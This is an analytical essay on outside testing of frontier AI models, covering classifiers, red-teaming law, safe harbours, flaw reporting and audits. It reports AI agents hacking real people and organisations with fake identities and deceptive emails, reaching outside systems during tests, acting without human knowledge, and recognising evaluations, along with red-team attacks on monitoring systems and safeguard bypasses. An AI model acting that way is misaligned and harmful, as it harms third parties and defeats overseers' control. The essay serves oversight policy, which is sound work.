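The categories make refusals easier to interpret. A tester who sees "bio" knows that a classifier blocked the question, whereas a refusal in ordinary text could come from the model's training or its system prompt. But the tester still doesn't know what the model would have answered.

The "frontier_llm" category is a particular obstacle for outside researchers. The European Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of serious risk that developers must assess. To measure that ability, outsiders have to give the model machine-learning tasks, and the classifier may block some of these as help for a competitor. Anthropic has a safety reason for this filter and also a commercial one, since its terms restrict the use of Claude to build competing models.

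The "reasoning_extraction" filter blocks prompts that ask the model to fill in a scratchpad or write out private notes before answering. Testers can still ask for a brief explanation of an answer.

Testers may also have to pay for refusals. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests in the "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction" categories, even if the model writes nothing. Anthropic says it has measured few false alarms in these categories and that charging makes large-scale attacks on the safeguards harder. The same charge applies to people testing those safeguards in good faith.

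### When another model answers

When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, API customers can choose to have the older Opus 4.8 answer it instead. The response then includes the name of the model that answered. If a tester's software records only the text of the answers, it will list both models' answers under one name.

Suppose a test has 100 hacking tasks. The classifier blocks 60 of them, the newer model solves 32 of the other 40, and the older model solves 18 of the blocked ones. The tester could report any of three scores:

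- 50 per cent, by counting every correct answer
- 32 per cent, by counting blocked tasks as failures
- 80 per cent, by leaving out the blocked tasks

The first score describes two models together, and the second is a fair measure of what a customer gets from the newer model alone. The third comes closest to the newer model's ability but leaves out the tasks that looked most dangerous, which may also be the hardest. A tester would have to switch the classifiers off to find out how many of all 100 tasks the newer model could solve. A tester who can't do that should at least report how many requests the classifiers blocked and which model answered each one.

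Once a conversation has passed to another model, Anthropic usually keeps sending its later messages there for about an hour. The text of these later answers doesn't show that a switch took place, though the response still names the model. If the classifier triggers partway through an answer, the second model may continue from the first one's words, so a single answer can contain text from both.

Developers let the UK AI Security Institute test models with the classifiers off, so it can see capabilities that safeguards would otherwise hide. In late July 2026 it gave agents internet access and told them to attack a simulated network. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that the institute recorded 19 actions against real people and organisations, including the use of fake identities and deceptive emails. Mythos 5 accounted for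 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Ordinary customers couldn't use Mythos 5, and Fable 5's classifiers would probably have blocked much of the hacking work.

These results don't show how often the models would break an explicit rule. OpenAI (2026) notes that nobody had told the agents what they could and couldn't do with open internet access, and the institute wasn't sure when the agents understood that their targets were real. The tests also put outsiders at risk, which an ordinary customer's test of Fable 5 would be less likely to do.

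### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can test an internal model if the developer lets them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started running small groups of agents without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made those groups hard to shut down.

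The companies had no right to approve the report, but they could redact their own non-public information, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to preserve its working relationships.

Access to a model doesn't show an evaluator how well the company supervises it. For that, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend assessments in which independent evaluators get much the same access as employees to systems, staff and documents, usually in the company's offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. By September 2026, when the paper came out, there had been two such assessments of AI developers:

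| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July and August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One from METR | Two from METR and one from Redwood Research |
| Time | Three weeks | Six days over three visits |
| Subject | Some of the systems that monitor and restrict internal agents | The agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face breach |
| Main result | Several new vulnerabilities | An independent account of what the agents did and why |

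At Anthropic, METR's David Rein attacked the company's monitoring systems to see what they would miss. Anthropic has since fixed some of the vulnerabilities he found. Rein expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but not every attack. METR (2026) says that none of the findings severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage. A customer couldn't have found any of these weaknesses, because they were in Anthropic's internal systems and not in Claude.

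In the OpenAI assessment, the company chose the dates covered and left out the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on its own systems and its response to the breach. The evaluators read transcripts but couldn't question the research model. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, so the evaluators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

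OpenAI could also redact non-public information from METR's report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits. It says that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its wording and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that evaluators work inside an AI company continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. They would keep editorial control, and the company could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluators would first assess the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the models' alignment.

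Companies reasonably object that on-site evaluators may come across trade secrets, that their findings could cause legal trouble, and that helping them takes staff time. The paper suggests supervision, vetting and a waiting period before an evaluator can work for a competitor. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators, and Amodei has committed to a continuing arrangement.

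An evaluator at OpenAI might not have prevented the breach. In late May, one of the company's teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with the 5 July incident didn't understand how significant this was. An evaluator who noticed the same thing would also have needed a way to get them to act. The paper therefore recommends that a named senior employee answer for the company's response, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body.

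## Terms of service, safe harbour and ways to report flaws

METR attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems with the company's permission. Unaffiliated testers work without such permission, under the same terms of service as every other customer, and some of the most useful tests violate those terms.

### What customers agree not to do

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users from bypassing its guardrails, for example by jailbreaking, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) tell ChatGPT users not to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and its services agreement, which also covers API keys, has the same rule. A tester who gets Anthropic's authorisation has an agreement with the developer and is no longer unaffiliated.

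Both companies also restrict automated data collection from their chat products. OpenAI's terms forbid users to extract output "automatically or programmatically", and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid bots and scripts without an API key or the company's explicit permission. Someone with 1,000 questions for the product that most people use therefore has to type them in by hand or break the terms. OpenAI also requires accurate information at registration, so anyone who repeated the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test with three invented 13-year-olds would break its terms.

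Anthropic's consumer terms also prohibit conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to detriment, "including reputational harms". Read literally, this clause could cover publishing an accurate but embarrassing finding.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. It concluded that the terms would prohibit research on breaching guardrails, whatever its purpose. The social network X added an explicit ban on jailbreaking in January 2026, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). These rules still allow much other testing, such as asking a chatbot about voting deadlines or scoring a model on mathematics problems through the API.

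### Hacking law and copyright law

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), covers access to a computer without authorisation. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that merely testing a system in ways its terms forbid could violate the Act. The Supreme Court narrowed the law a year later in Van Buren v. United States. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) explains that people with some valid access to a computer system aren't liable for using it in ways the owner dislikes.

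A jailbreaker usually has a valid account. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that clever prompting can hardly be called hacking, since the user doesn't fake a password or break through any restriction in the code. That seems right for most of the work described here, but courts have not settled how the law applies to attacks on AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) notes that a separate part of the CFAA covers causing damage, which includes making a system less available. A tester whose automated attack slowed the service for other customers would face more legal risk.

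Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Researchers asked for an exemption to study the trustworthiness of AI, and NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises on such requests, supported them. The Librarian of Congress refused in October 2024. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* quotes the Register of Copyrights, who thought the researchers' problems came from "third-party control of online platforms" rather than section 1201. But according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Copyright Office also made clear that common AI research techniques don't violate section 1201 by themselves.

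Contract law is therefore the more realistic risk. Anthropic's consumer terms make customers responsible for the company's losses from a breach, including its lawyers' fees. OpenAI sends most disputes with individual users to private arbitration.

### Bans and threats on record

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withhold most details to protect the researchers. In the one case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted images, and the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. Midjourney also warned users whose infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You".

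The clearest legal threat in the paper comes from The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. But the newspaper was already OpenAI's opponent in court, so the episode is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat an academic.

In the best-documented recent ban, OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher known as log4j for "cyber abuse" on 23 October 2026. He had been using its tools to examine the software in his own Samsung television, not to test a model. OpenAI restored the account 11 days later and apologised, according to *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Other customers had similar trouble, and an OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" (quoted in *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*).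 If OpenAI can mistake work on a television for an attack, it could easily make the same mistake about someone trying to jailbreak a model in good faith.

Governments can also apply pressure. During the Fable 5 dispute, officials portrayed the outside expert Anthropic had consulted as a "radical Democrat". Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) describes a wider worry that the government was creating unwritten rules for AI security research.

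### How much research the fear prevents

Nobody has measured how much legal uncertainty deters or changes this research. Longpre and Kapoor's group base their account on informal discussions among themselves and colleagues. They heard of researchers who delayed work, chose milder attacks or shared results only with personal contacts. They acknowledge that their sample excludes anyone who avoided the research entirely because of the legal uncertainty. That omission could make the problem look smaller than it is, but the people they asked were also campaigning for a remedy, which could make it look larger.

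Other statements about a chilling effect add less evidence than their number suggests. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Letter Class 4 HPC and Joint Academic Researchers* (2024) infers a "high likelihood of chilling effect" from how many people signed an open letter. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute writes that many researchers don't report flaws, but she is repeating a claim from a paper by the same group of campaigners. Davidson and colleagues read the terms but didn't interview anyone affected. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* gives lack of evidence as one reason the copyright exemption was refused.

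Fear clearly doesn't stop everyone. Researchers have published attacks on every major developer's models, and Longpre and Kapoor's group describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. But the fear is probably real and probably affects what people study, especially if they need the same account for other work. To find out how many studies it prevents, someone would have to survey researchers who considered such a project and dropped it.

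### Two promises in a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. Longpre and Kapoor's group separate the two parts and offer model wording for each:

| | Legal part | Access part |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | No lawsuit over good-faith research | No penalty on the researcher's account |
| How it works | The company treats the research as authorised under the CFAA, makes no claim under section 1201 and waives conflicting terms | Independent review of research proposals, a transparent appeals process, and reinstatement after a mistaken ban |
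| What it leaves open | Criminal law | Telling researchers from attackers while an attack is under way |

In return, researchers would test only the systems in scope, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

One objection to a safe harbour is that every attacker would claim to be a researcher. Longpre and Kapoor's group reply that the protection depends on what people did, which they must be able to justify afterwards. This answers the objection well for lawsuits, since a court has months to look at the evidence, but less well for bans, because a company that sees someone extracting instructions for a weapon has to act at once. The group therefore suggests that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and answer for any misuse of their API keys. A quick appeal may be the most a company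 can offer researchers who have not been vetted.

A safe harbour for good-faith research is much less reassuring when the company decides what counts as good faith, as Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to do in 2024. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt. CyberScoop notes that it builds on a 2022 Justice Department policy against bringing federal charges against good-faith security researchers. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing.

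### What developers offer now

Most large developers pay for reports of flaws or at least accept them. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems, four of them run by or for leading developers:

| Channel | Accepts | Anonymous reports | Route to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes |
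| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's "Report Content" form | Safety incidents | No | No |

Reporting programmes are often narrow in scope. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts reports of only three in its programme, and it sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere. A researcher who found that a chatbot flatters distressed users might not know which form to fill in. Many of the AI researchers consulted for *FLARE-AI* didn't know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels existed.

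Confidentiality rules vary by programme. OpenAI's 2025 bounties for jailbreaks of its biology safeguards put participants' prompts, the model's answers and all findings under a non-disclosure agreement. People who join on such terms are no longer unaffiliated. Testers remain independent if they only tell a company about a flaw, as the researchers who extracted ChatGPT's training data did. They can also remain independent under a safe harbour if the company writes it into the terms that every customer accepts. Davidson and colleagues propose something similar, a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight.

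### Flaws that several companies share

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models may have to fill in five different forms. If they tell only one company, the other four stay exposed. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, make three proposals to fix this:

1. Researchers would use a standard flaw report. It would identify the system, explain how to reproduce the flaw and, where possible, state how often it appears.
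2. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security, with a safe harbour for people who follow the rules.
3. A coordination centre would pass each report to every affected company and, after a delay, to the public.

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel add that the centre would set the length of the delay and handle requests to extend it.

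FLARE-AI is a working version of the first proposal and part of the third. The online form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the reporter answers yes to the last, the form stops and directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions follow. Only six of up to 30 fields are compulsory. The form then produces a file that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can just download the file, or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases at once. FLARE-AI doesn't store a copy.

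Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Security researchers tested early versions by using them to report real flaws they had already found. They complained about ambiguous terms and the lack of an "unknown" option, and the designers made changes. Some ambiguity remains. The sample report classes the extraction of parameters from OpenAI's models as an incident that has already caused harm, though the researchers had OpenAI's permission.

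These sessions tested whether people could use the form. The designers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. The form also can't make companies cooperate, and its designers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when a flaw probably affects both.

### The European Code's promise to evaluators

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further on access than any of these schemes. Signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release. This covers the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. Signatories must also publish their criteria for choosing evaluators.

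The Code also contains a safe harbour, in which signatories promise not to retaliate by legal or technical means against evaluators for testing or publishing, provided that the evaluators don't disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. Evaluators must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

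This would remove several of the obstacles testers now face, but only for evaluators a company selects, so it would not protect a student with an ordinary account.

The public record doesn't establish that any signatory has kept this promise. The prohibitions in Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms make no exception for evaluators under the Code, though a separate agreement could. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* have the same ban on bypassing safeguards as the American version. Anthropic's programme for outside researchers offers some retired models, which is not what the Code asks for. A company that complies could easily prove it by naming evaluators who have used a helpful-only version of a model now on sale.

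### Publishing at once, later or never

The case for publishing immediately is strongest when the harm is already happening and causing it takes no special technique. When Grok was publicly replying to users with images that undressed women, waiting 90 days to publish would have protected only xAI. Publishing also lets people stop using a product or keep their children off it.

A delay makes more sense for a technique that defeats working safeguards, because it gives the company a chance to fix the problem before criminals read about it. Software researchers have delayed publication for this reason for years. But a fix for a language model may block only one attack, as with ChatGPT's memorised text, so publishing after the 90 days may still be unsafe. Other companies with the same flaw also need the warning.

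Some people would never publish certain details, such as a reliable way to get help with biological weapons from an open-weight model. The developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so the instructions would stay dangerous however long publication was delayed. This is a strong argument for withholding the prompts, but not for hiding the flaw. FAR.AI published its success rates against DeepSeek's safeguards, and a business or a regulator can see from those figures alone that the safeguards barely work.

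But other researchers can't check a result without the method, as with Pliny's "universal" jailbreak. A coordination centre could ask trusted specialists to repeat such an attack and publish only whether it worked. The centre would then hold a collection of unfixed flaws, and FLARE-AI's designers warn that attackers would have good reason to target it.

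## Whether testing after release can replace independent access before it

A flaw may do little harm if outsiders report it and the company fixes it within a week. If most flaws were fixed that quickly and did little harm, companies wouldn't need to give outsiders access before release. They could run their own tests, release the model, and rely on the public to find what they missed.

For this plan to deal with a given risk, five premises have to be true:

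1. The risky model becomes public.
2. The public interface shows the risk.
3. Outsiders find it before someone exploits it.
4. The finding leads to a correction.
5. The harm done in the meantime is tolerable.

These five premises are hard to satisfy together. If each were true of 80% of risks, independently of the others, all five would be true of only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice, they tend to be true of the same risks, so the real share could be higher. For example, GPT-4o's flattery appeared in the public product, users noticed it almost at once, and OpenAI could restore an earlier version in about a day.

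OpenAI has long defended a milder idea, iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages and learning from how people use them. But it also lets outsiders test some models before launch. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it released Fable 5 and counted on monitoring to catch attacks that its testers couldn't rule out. The full claim, that testing after release can replace independent access before it, is still worth examining because this substitution happens whenever a company releases a model that no outsider has tested.

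### Damage done before release

Companies make money by selling models, so a dangerous model will usually reach customers eventually. A model with hundreds of millions of users also has far more chances to do harm than one that only a few thousand employees can use.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a clever misaligned model would already do damage during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face breach fits that description, since OpenAI had never meant to release the model that did most of it.

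Even if the company releases the model, it may cause damage beforehand. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One case, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic didn't release to customers until 5 February.

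Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that even the kinds of misalignment it considers most likely to reach customers are less likely to cause catastrophic harm through customers' use than through use inside the company. The report covers an internal model, identified only as Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

Early access for outsiders might not have prevented these incidents either, since an outside evaluation partner had built all four of the tests in which Claude reached the internet. This is a good argument against relying on a few days of access just before launch, but it doesn't support release-and-correct, because customers had no chance to find the problem. METR (2026) considers periodic assessment of a whole company more promising than testing one model at its public release. Such an assessment could include internal models, whether or not the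 company ever sold them.

### What customers can't bring out

For many faults, such as Grok's searches for Elon Musk's opinions, the public product is the right place to look.

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than a model's outputs. With access to the model's internals, auditors can run stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it, which may bring out dangerous abilities that prompting doesn't. Documents about its training and the company's own test results help them decide where to look. This argument is about how much access auditors get, not when they get it, so an evaluator with only black-box access a month before launch faces many of the same limits as a customer after release.

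In the British institute's test, for example, Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Testers can find behaviour that common without millions of users, but they need a version of the model without the classifiers.

The best argument for relying on testing after release is that if ordinary customers can't bring out a danger, criminals with the same accounts can't either. This is largely right for misuse of the public product, as long as the safeguards work. If they fail, the capabilities they blocked become available at once, and outsiders who have tested only the version with safeguards can't say how serious that is. Officials were in much the same position when they heard that Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The argument also doesn't cover employees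 and approved customers, who may use versions with fewer safeguards, or a model that misbehaves without being asked to.

### The race between testers and attackers

The public has found some flaws very quickly, and Amazon's researchers needed at most three days with Fable 5. But attackers get a new model on the same day as honest testers. Suppose both groups search independently, and each has a constant chance of finding a given flaw at any moment. The probability that the testers find it first is

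a / (a + b)

where a is the testers' rate of discovery and b is the attackers'. If testers find flaws nine times as fast, they win 90 per cent of the time. Even then, the chance that they win every race for ten separate flaws is only 35 per cent.

Nobody knows how often testers find a flaw before attackers do. Testers usually publish what they find, while attackers have good reason to keep quiet, so the public record overstates how often testers are first. Nobody had reported that ChatGPT leaked memorised text on a large scale before researchers recognised it, but someone may have used the leak without reporting it.

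The model may also overestimate the danger of release-and-correct, since an attacker who finds a flaw still has to turn it into an attack. That can take time, and the company's monitoring may catch the attempt, though outsiders can't check how good the monitoring is. Independent access before release gives testers a head start, but its value depends on how long they get.

### Getting a flaw fixed

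Companies have corrected many of the faults that outsiders reported. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to protect their models' parameters, and Anthropic trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique.

Other corrections were partial or slow. A filter against repeated words would not remove the memorised text from ChatGPT. The procedure for extracting whole books still worked on some systems three months after the researchers reported it. A company also has to agree that a behaviour is a fault before it will fix it. Musk reposted Grok's bikini pictures while other people were objecting to them, and X restricted the feature only after a public outcry.

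Evaluators with privileged access can't force a correction either. Anthropic released Fable 5 despite the British institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak. METR (2026) used some non-public material to review Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or weaker models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim, but it published the review in May 2026, when Opus 4.6 had already been on sale for three months.

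Early access gives the company more choices. If it learns about a flaw before launch, it can postpone the launch or retrain the model without taking anything away from customers. After launch, withdrawing the model interrupts people's work, so the company has a stronger reason to prefer a quick patch. Charnock and colleagues make the related point that customers' tests come too late to improve the decision to release.

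### The same flaw in a hosted model and a downloaded one

Delaying a release can also do harm. Security workers lost the use of Fable 5 for nearly three weeks while it was suspended, and a similar wait before every launch would keep useful tools from many people who would never misuse them. If the harm from early release is small and temporary, accepting it may be better than waiting.

Suppose a model has a flaw that lets one criminal a day get real help with a cyberattack. Outsiders report the flaw ten days after release, and the developer fixes it five days later. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, 15 criminals will have used the flaw by then, and the fix stops anyone else from using it.

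Now suppose the developer had published the model's parameters for anyone to download. The testers find the flaw just as quickly, and the developer releases a corrected version on the same day, but criminals can keep using the copies they already have. At the same rate, the flaw will have helped 365 of them after a year, and news of it may attract others. Better testing after release would hardly change this, because even a report on the first day would come too late to recall the copies.

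The kind of harm matters as much as the kind of model. If one of the first 15 criminals had got help making a pathogen, shutting down the hosted model would not remove the pathogen. If the flaw only made the model give last year's voting deadline, the downloaded copies would be much less worrying, because voters can check the date elsewhere.

| | Harm that people can avoid or repair | Harm that nobody can undo |
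|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Release-and-correct can work if the company acts quickly | A correction limits further harm, but the first case may already be a disaster |
| Downloaded model | Old copies keep the flaw, though people can work around it | Testing has to come before release |

Being able to withdraw a product keeps harm small only if the company does so quickly. X could have switched off Grok's image feature at any time, yet Grok posted an estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The women in those images also had no say in whether the harm was tolerable.

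The best downloadable models trail the leading closed models by about three months. Dangerous abilities should therefore appear first in closed models, and public testing of those could warn everyone else. The warning would be some help, but three months is not long, and classifiers on the closed model may hide the ability. It also helps only if the open-weight developer then tests its own model before publishing it. That test should measure what the model can do with its safeguards removed, because people who download it can train them away.

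### Who thinks outside testers need early access

Charnock and colleagues argue that testing the commercial product is not enough to assess dangerous abilities. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it never sells and how it makes safety decisions. Casper co-wrote both papers as well as his own, so the agreement among the three is less independent than it looks.

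Longpre and colleagues, who proposed the shared system for reporting flaws, argue mainly for third-party testing after release, which is compatible with early access for other people. They say a company's own evaluation isn't enough, and that outsiders with different expertise can find what its staff overlook. The same argument applies to evaluation by a handful of invited experts, who may share some of the company's blind spots.

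### Whether good early access would make outside testing unnecessary

The reverse claim is that independent access before release can replace testing after it. Invited evaluators can have everything a customer has and more, so if a company gave them helpful-only versions of the model, access to its internals and enough time, customers' tests might seem to add nothing.

Evaluators seldom get enough time. Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some testers told Axios that they now get much less time, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often share one API connection with a cap on requests, so they can't run large tests in the time they have.

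Suppose an evaluation team has a 2 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw on each working day. It would have a 10 per cent chance of finding the flaw in five days and a 33 per cent chance in the European Code's 20 days. A similar team with a year of access after release, about 250 working days, would have a 99 per cent chance. The daily rate is invented, and the search may be slower or impossible with only the access customers have. But for flaws that customers can find, even a generous period before launch is short compared with the time a model spends on sale.

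Money also limits what outside researchers can test. A client asked EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test using serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a test with only 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. One frontier company dismissed the problem and told Canal that its model could find new vulnerabilities on the open internet, which would save money but put other people's systems at risk.

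Older tests are cheaper, but many models now do so well on routine cybersecurity tests that the scores barely distinguish them. Amin Karbasi of Cisco said that if every model scores 95 per cent, companies may have trained on the test. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, pointed out that models also complicate testing by recognising that they are being evaluated. More time for testing would not necessarily solve that problem.

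Chan attributes the short testing periods, limited API access and expensive tests to the fact that companies give access voluntarily. As a result, he said, "you have to stay on their good side." Confidentiality terms may also prevent an evaluator from saying publicly what access it lacked. Researchers who test released models as customers can publish an embarrassing result without worrying about whether they will be invited to test the next model before launch, although they may lose their accounts if they break the terms of service.

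Some faults also appear only after the evaluators have finished. The instructions that led Grok to praise Hitler were added to the product months after the model was. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend continuous automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as API behavior. Unaffiliated researchers have already done some of this by tracking commercial models every hour.

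Evaluators with better access would also miss some useful ideas, so they benefit from having many other people try things they didn't think of. Betley's group discovered emergent misalignment while studying something else, and the Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards with a request that bounty hunters had not found in a thousand hours of work.

### A finding that required inside access

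METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report are an example of work that customers can't do. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Their agreement is therefore less reassuring for later models, since those limits disappear as models improve.

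The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading some examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. No unaffiliated tester could have reached that conclusion, because the evidence was in neither the product nor the published report.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight", and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR says the company's comments led to only minor edits and changed none of the conclusions. Still, if companies can veto reviews, the public may see only the ones the companies were willing to accept.

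METR had more access for its next review, including a private version of the report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions were important to the findings.

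Both reviews came out more than three months after the mid-July date they covered. METR published these conclusions after the models were in use, but it could reach them because of how much it saw. Independent access can therefore still be valuable after a release, as long as it goes well beyond what customers get.

The prospect of an outside review can also lead a company to search its own records more thoroughly. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 test transcripts before it disclosed three of its cybersecurity incidents on 30 July. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff found a set the scan had missed, which contained the January incident with Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

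### The auditors due by 31 December

Six companies have agreed to let outsiders assess their internal controls, but it is unclear how much those outsiders will see. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for internal controls during training and deployment, a team to check those controls, an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and oversight by a board committee. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

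According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company agreed to hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before there are agreed standards to check against. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

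The published commitments also set no terms for auditors' access. Under the accord, auditors are to assess whether a company's controls work, which would be hard without seeing its internal systems. But the White House said in December that the auditor's job was "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor could do some of that with an ordinary API account, and would then see little more than other customers do.

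Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that had helped design the controls it audits, or limit the audit so narrowly that it left out the main risks. These gaps are real, although Desai's firm sells this kind of assessment and would benefit from stricter qualifications.

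Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance that can be used to judge the audits. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, as a minimum for frontier AI, but the published commitments don't require even that. They recommend that the leading companies move soon to the second, where auditors see more non-public information, rely less on what the company tells them and assess risks across the organisation. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible.

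Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to check that they comply with its rules, according to Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments. One of those rules is that a developer must publish how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. A company could presumably pass that part of the audit by accurately describing an arrangement that gives outsiders very little access.
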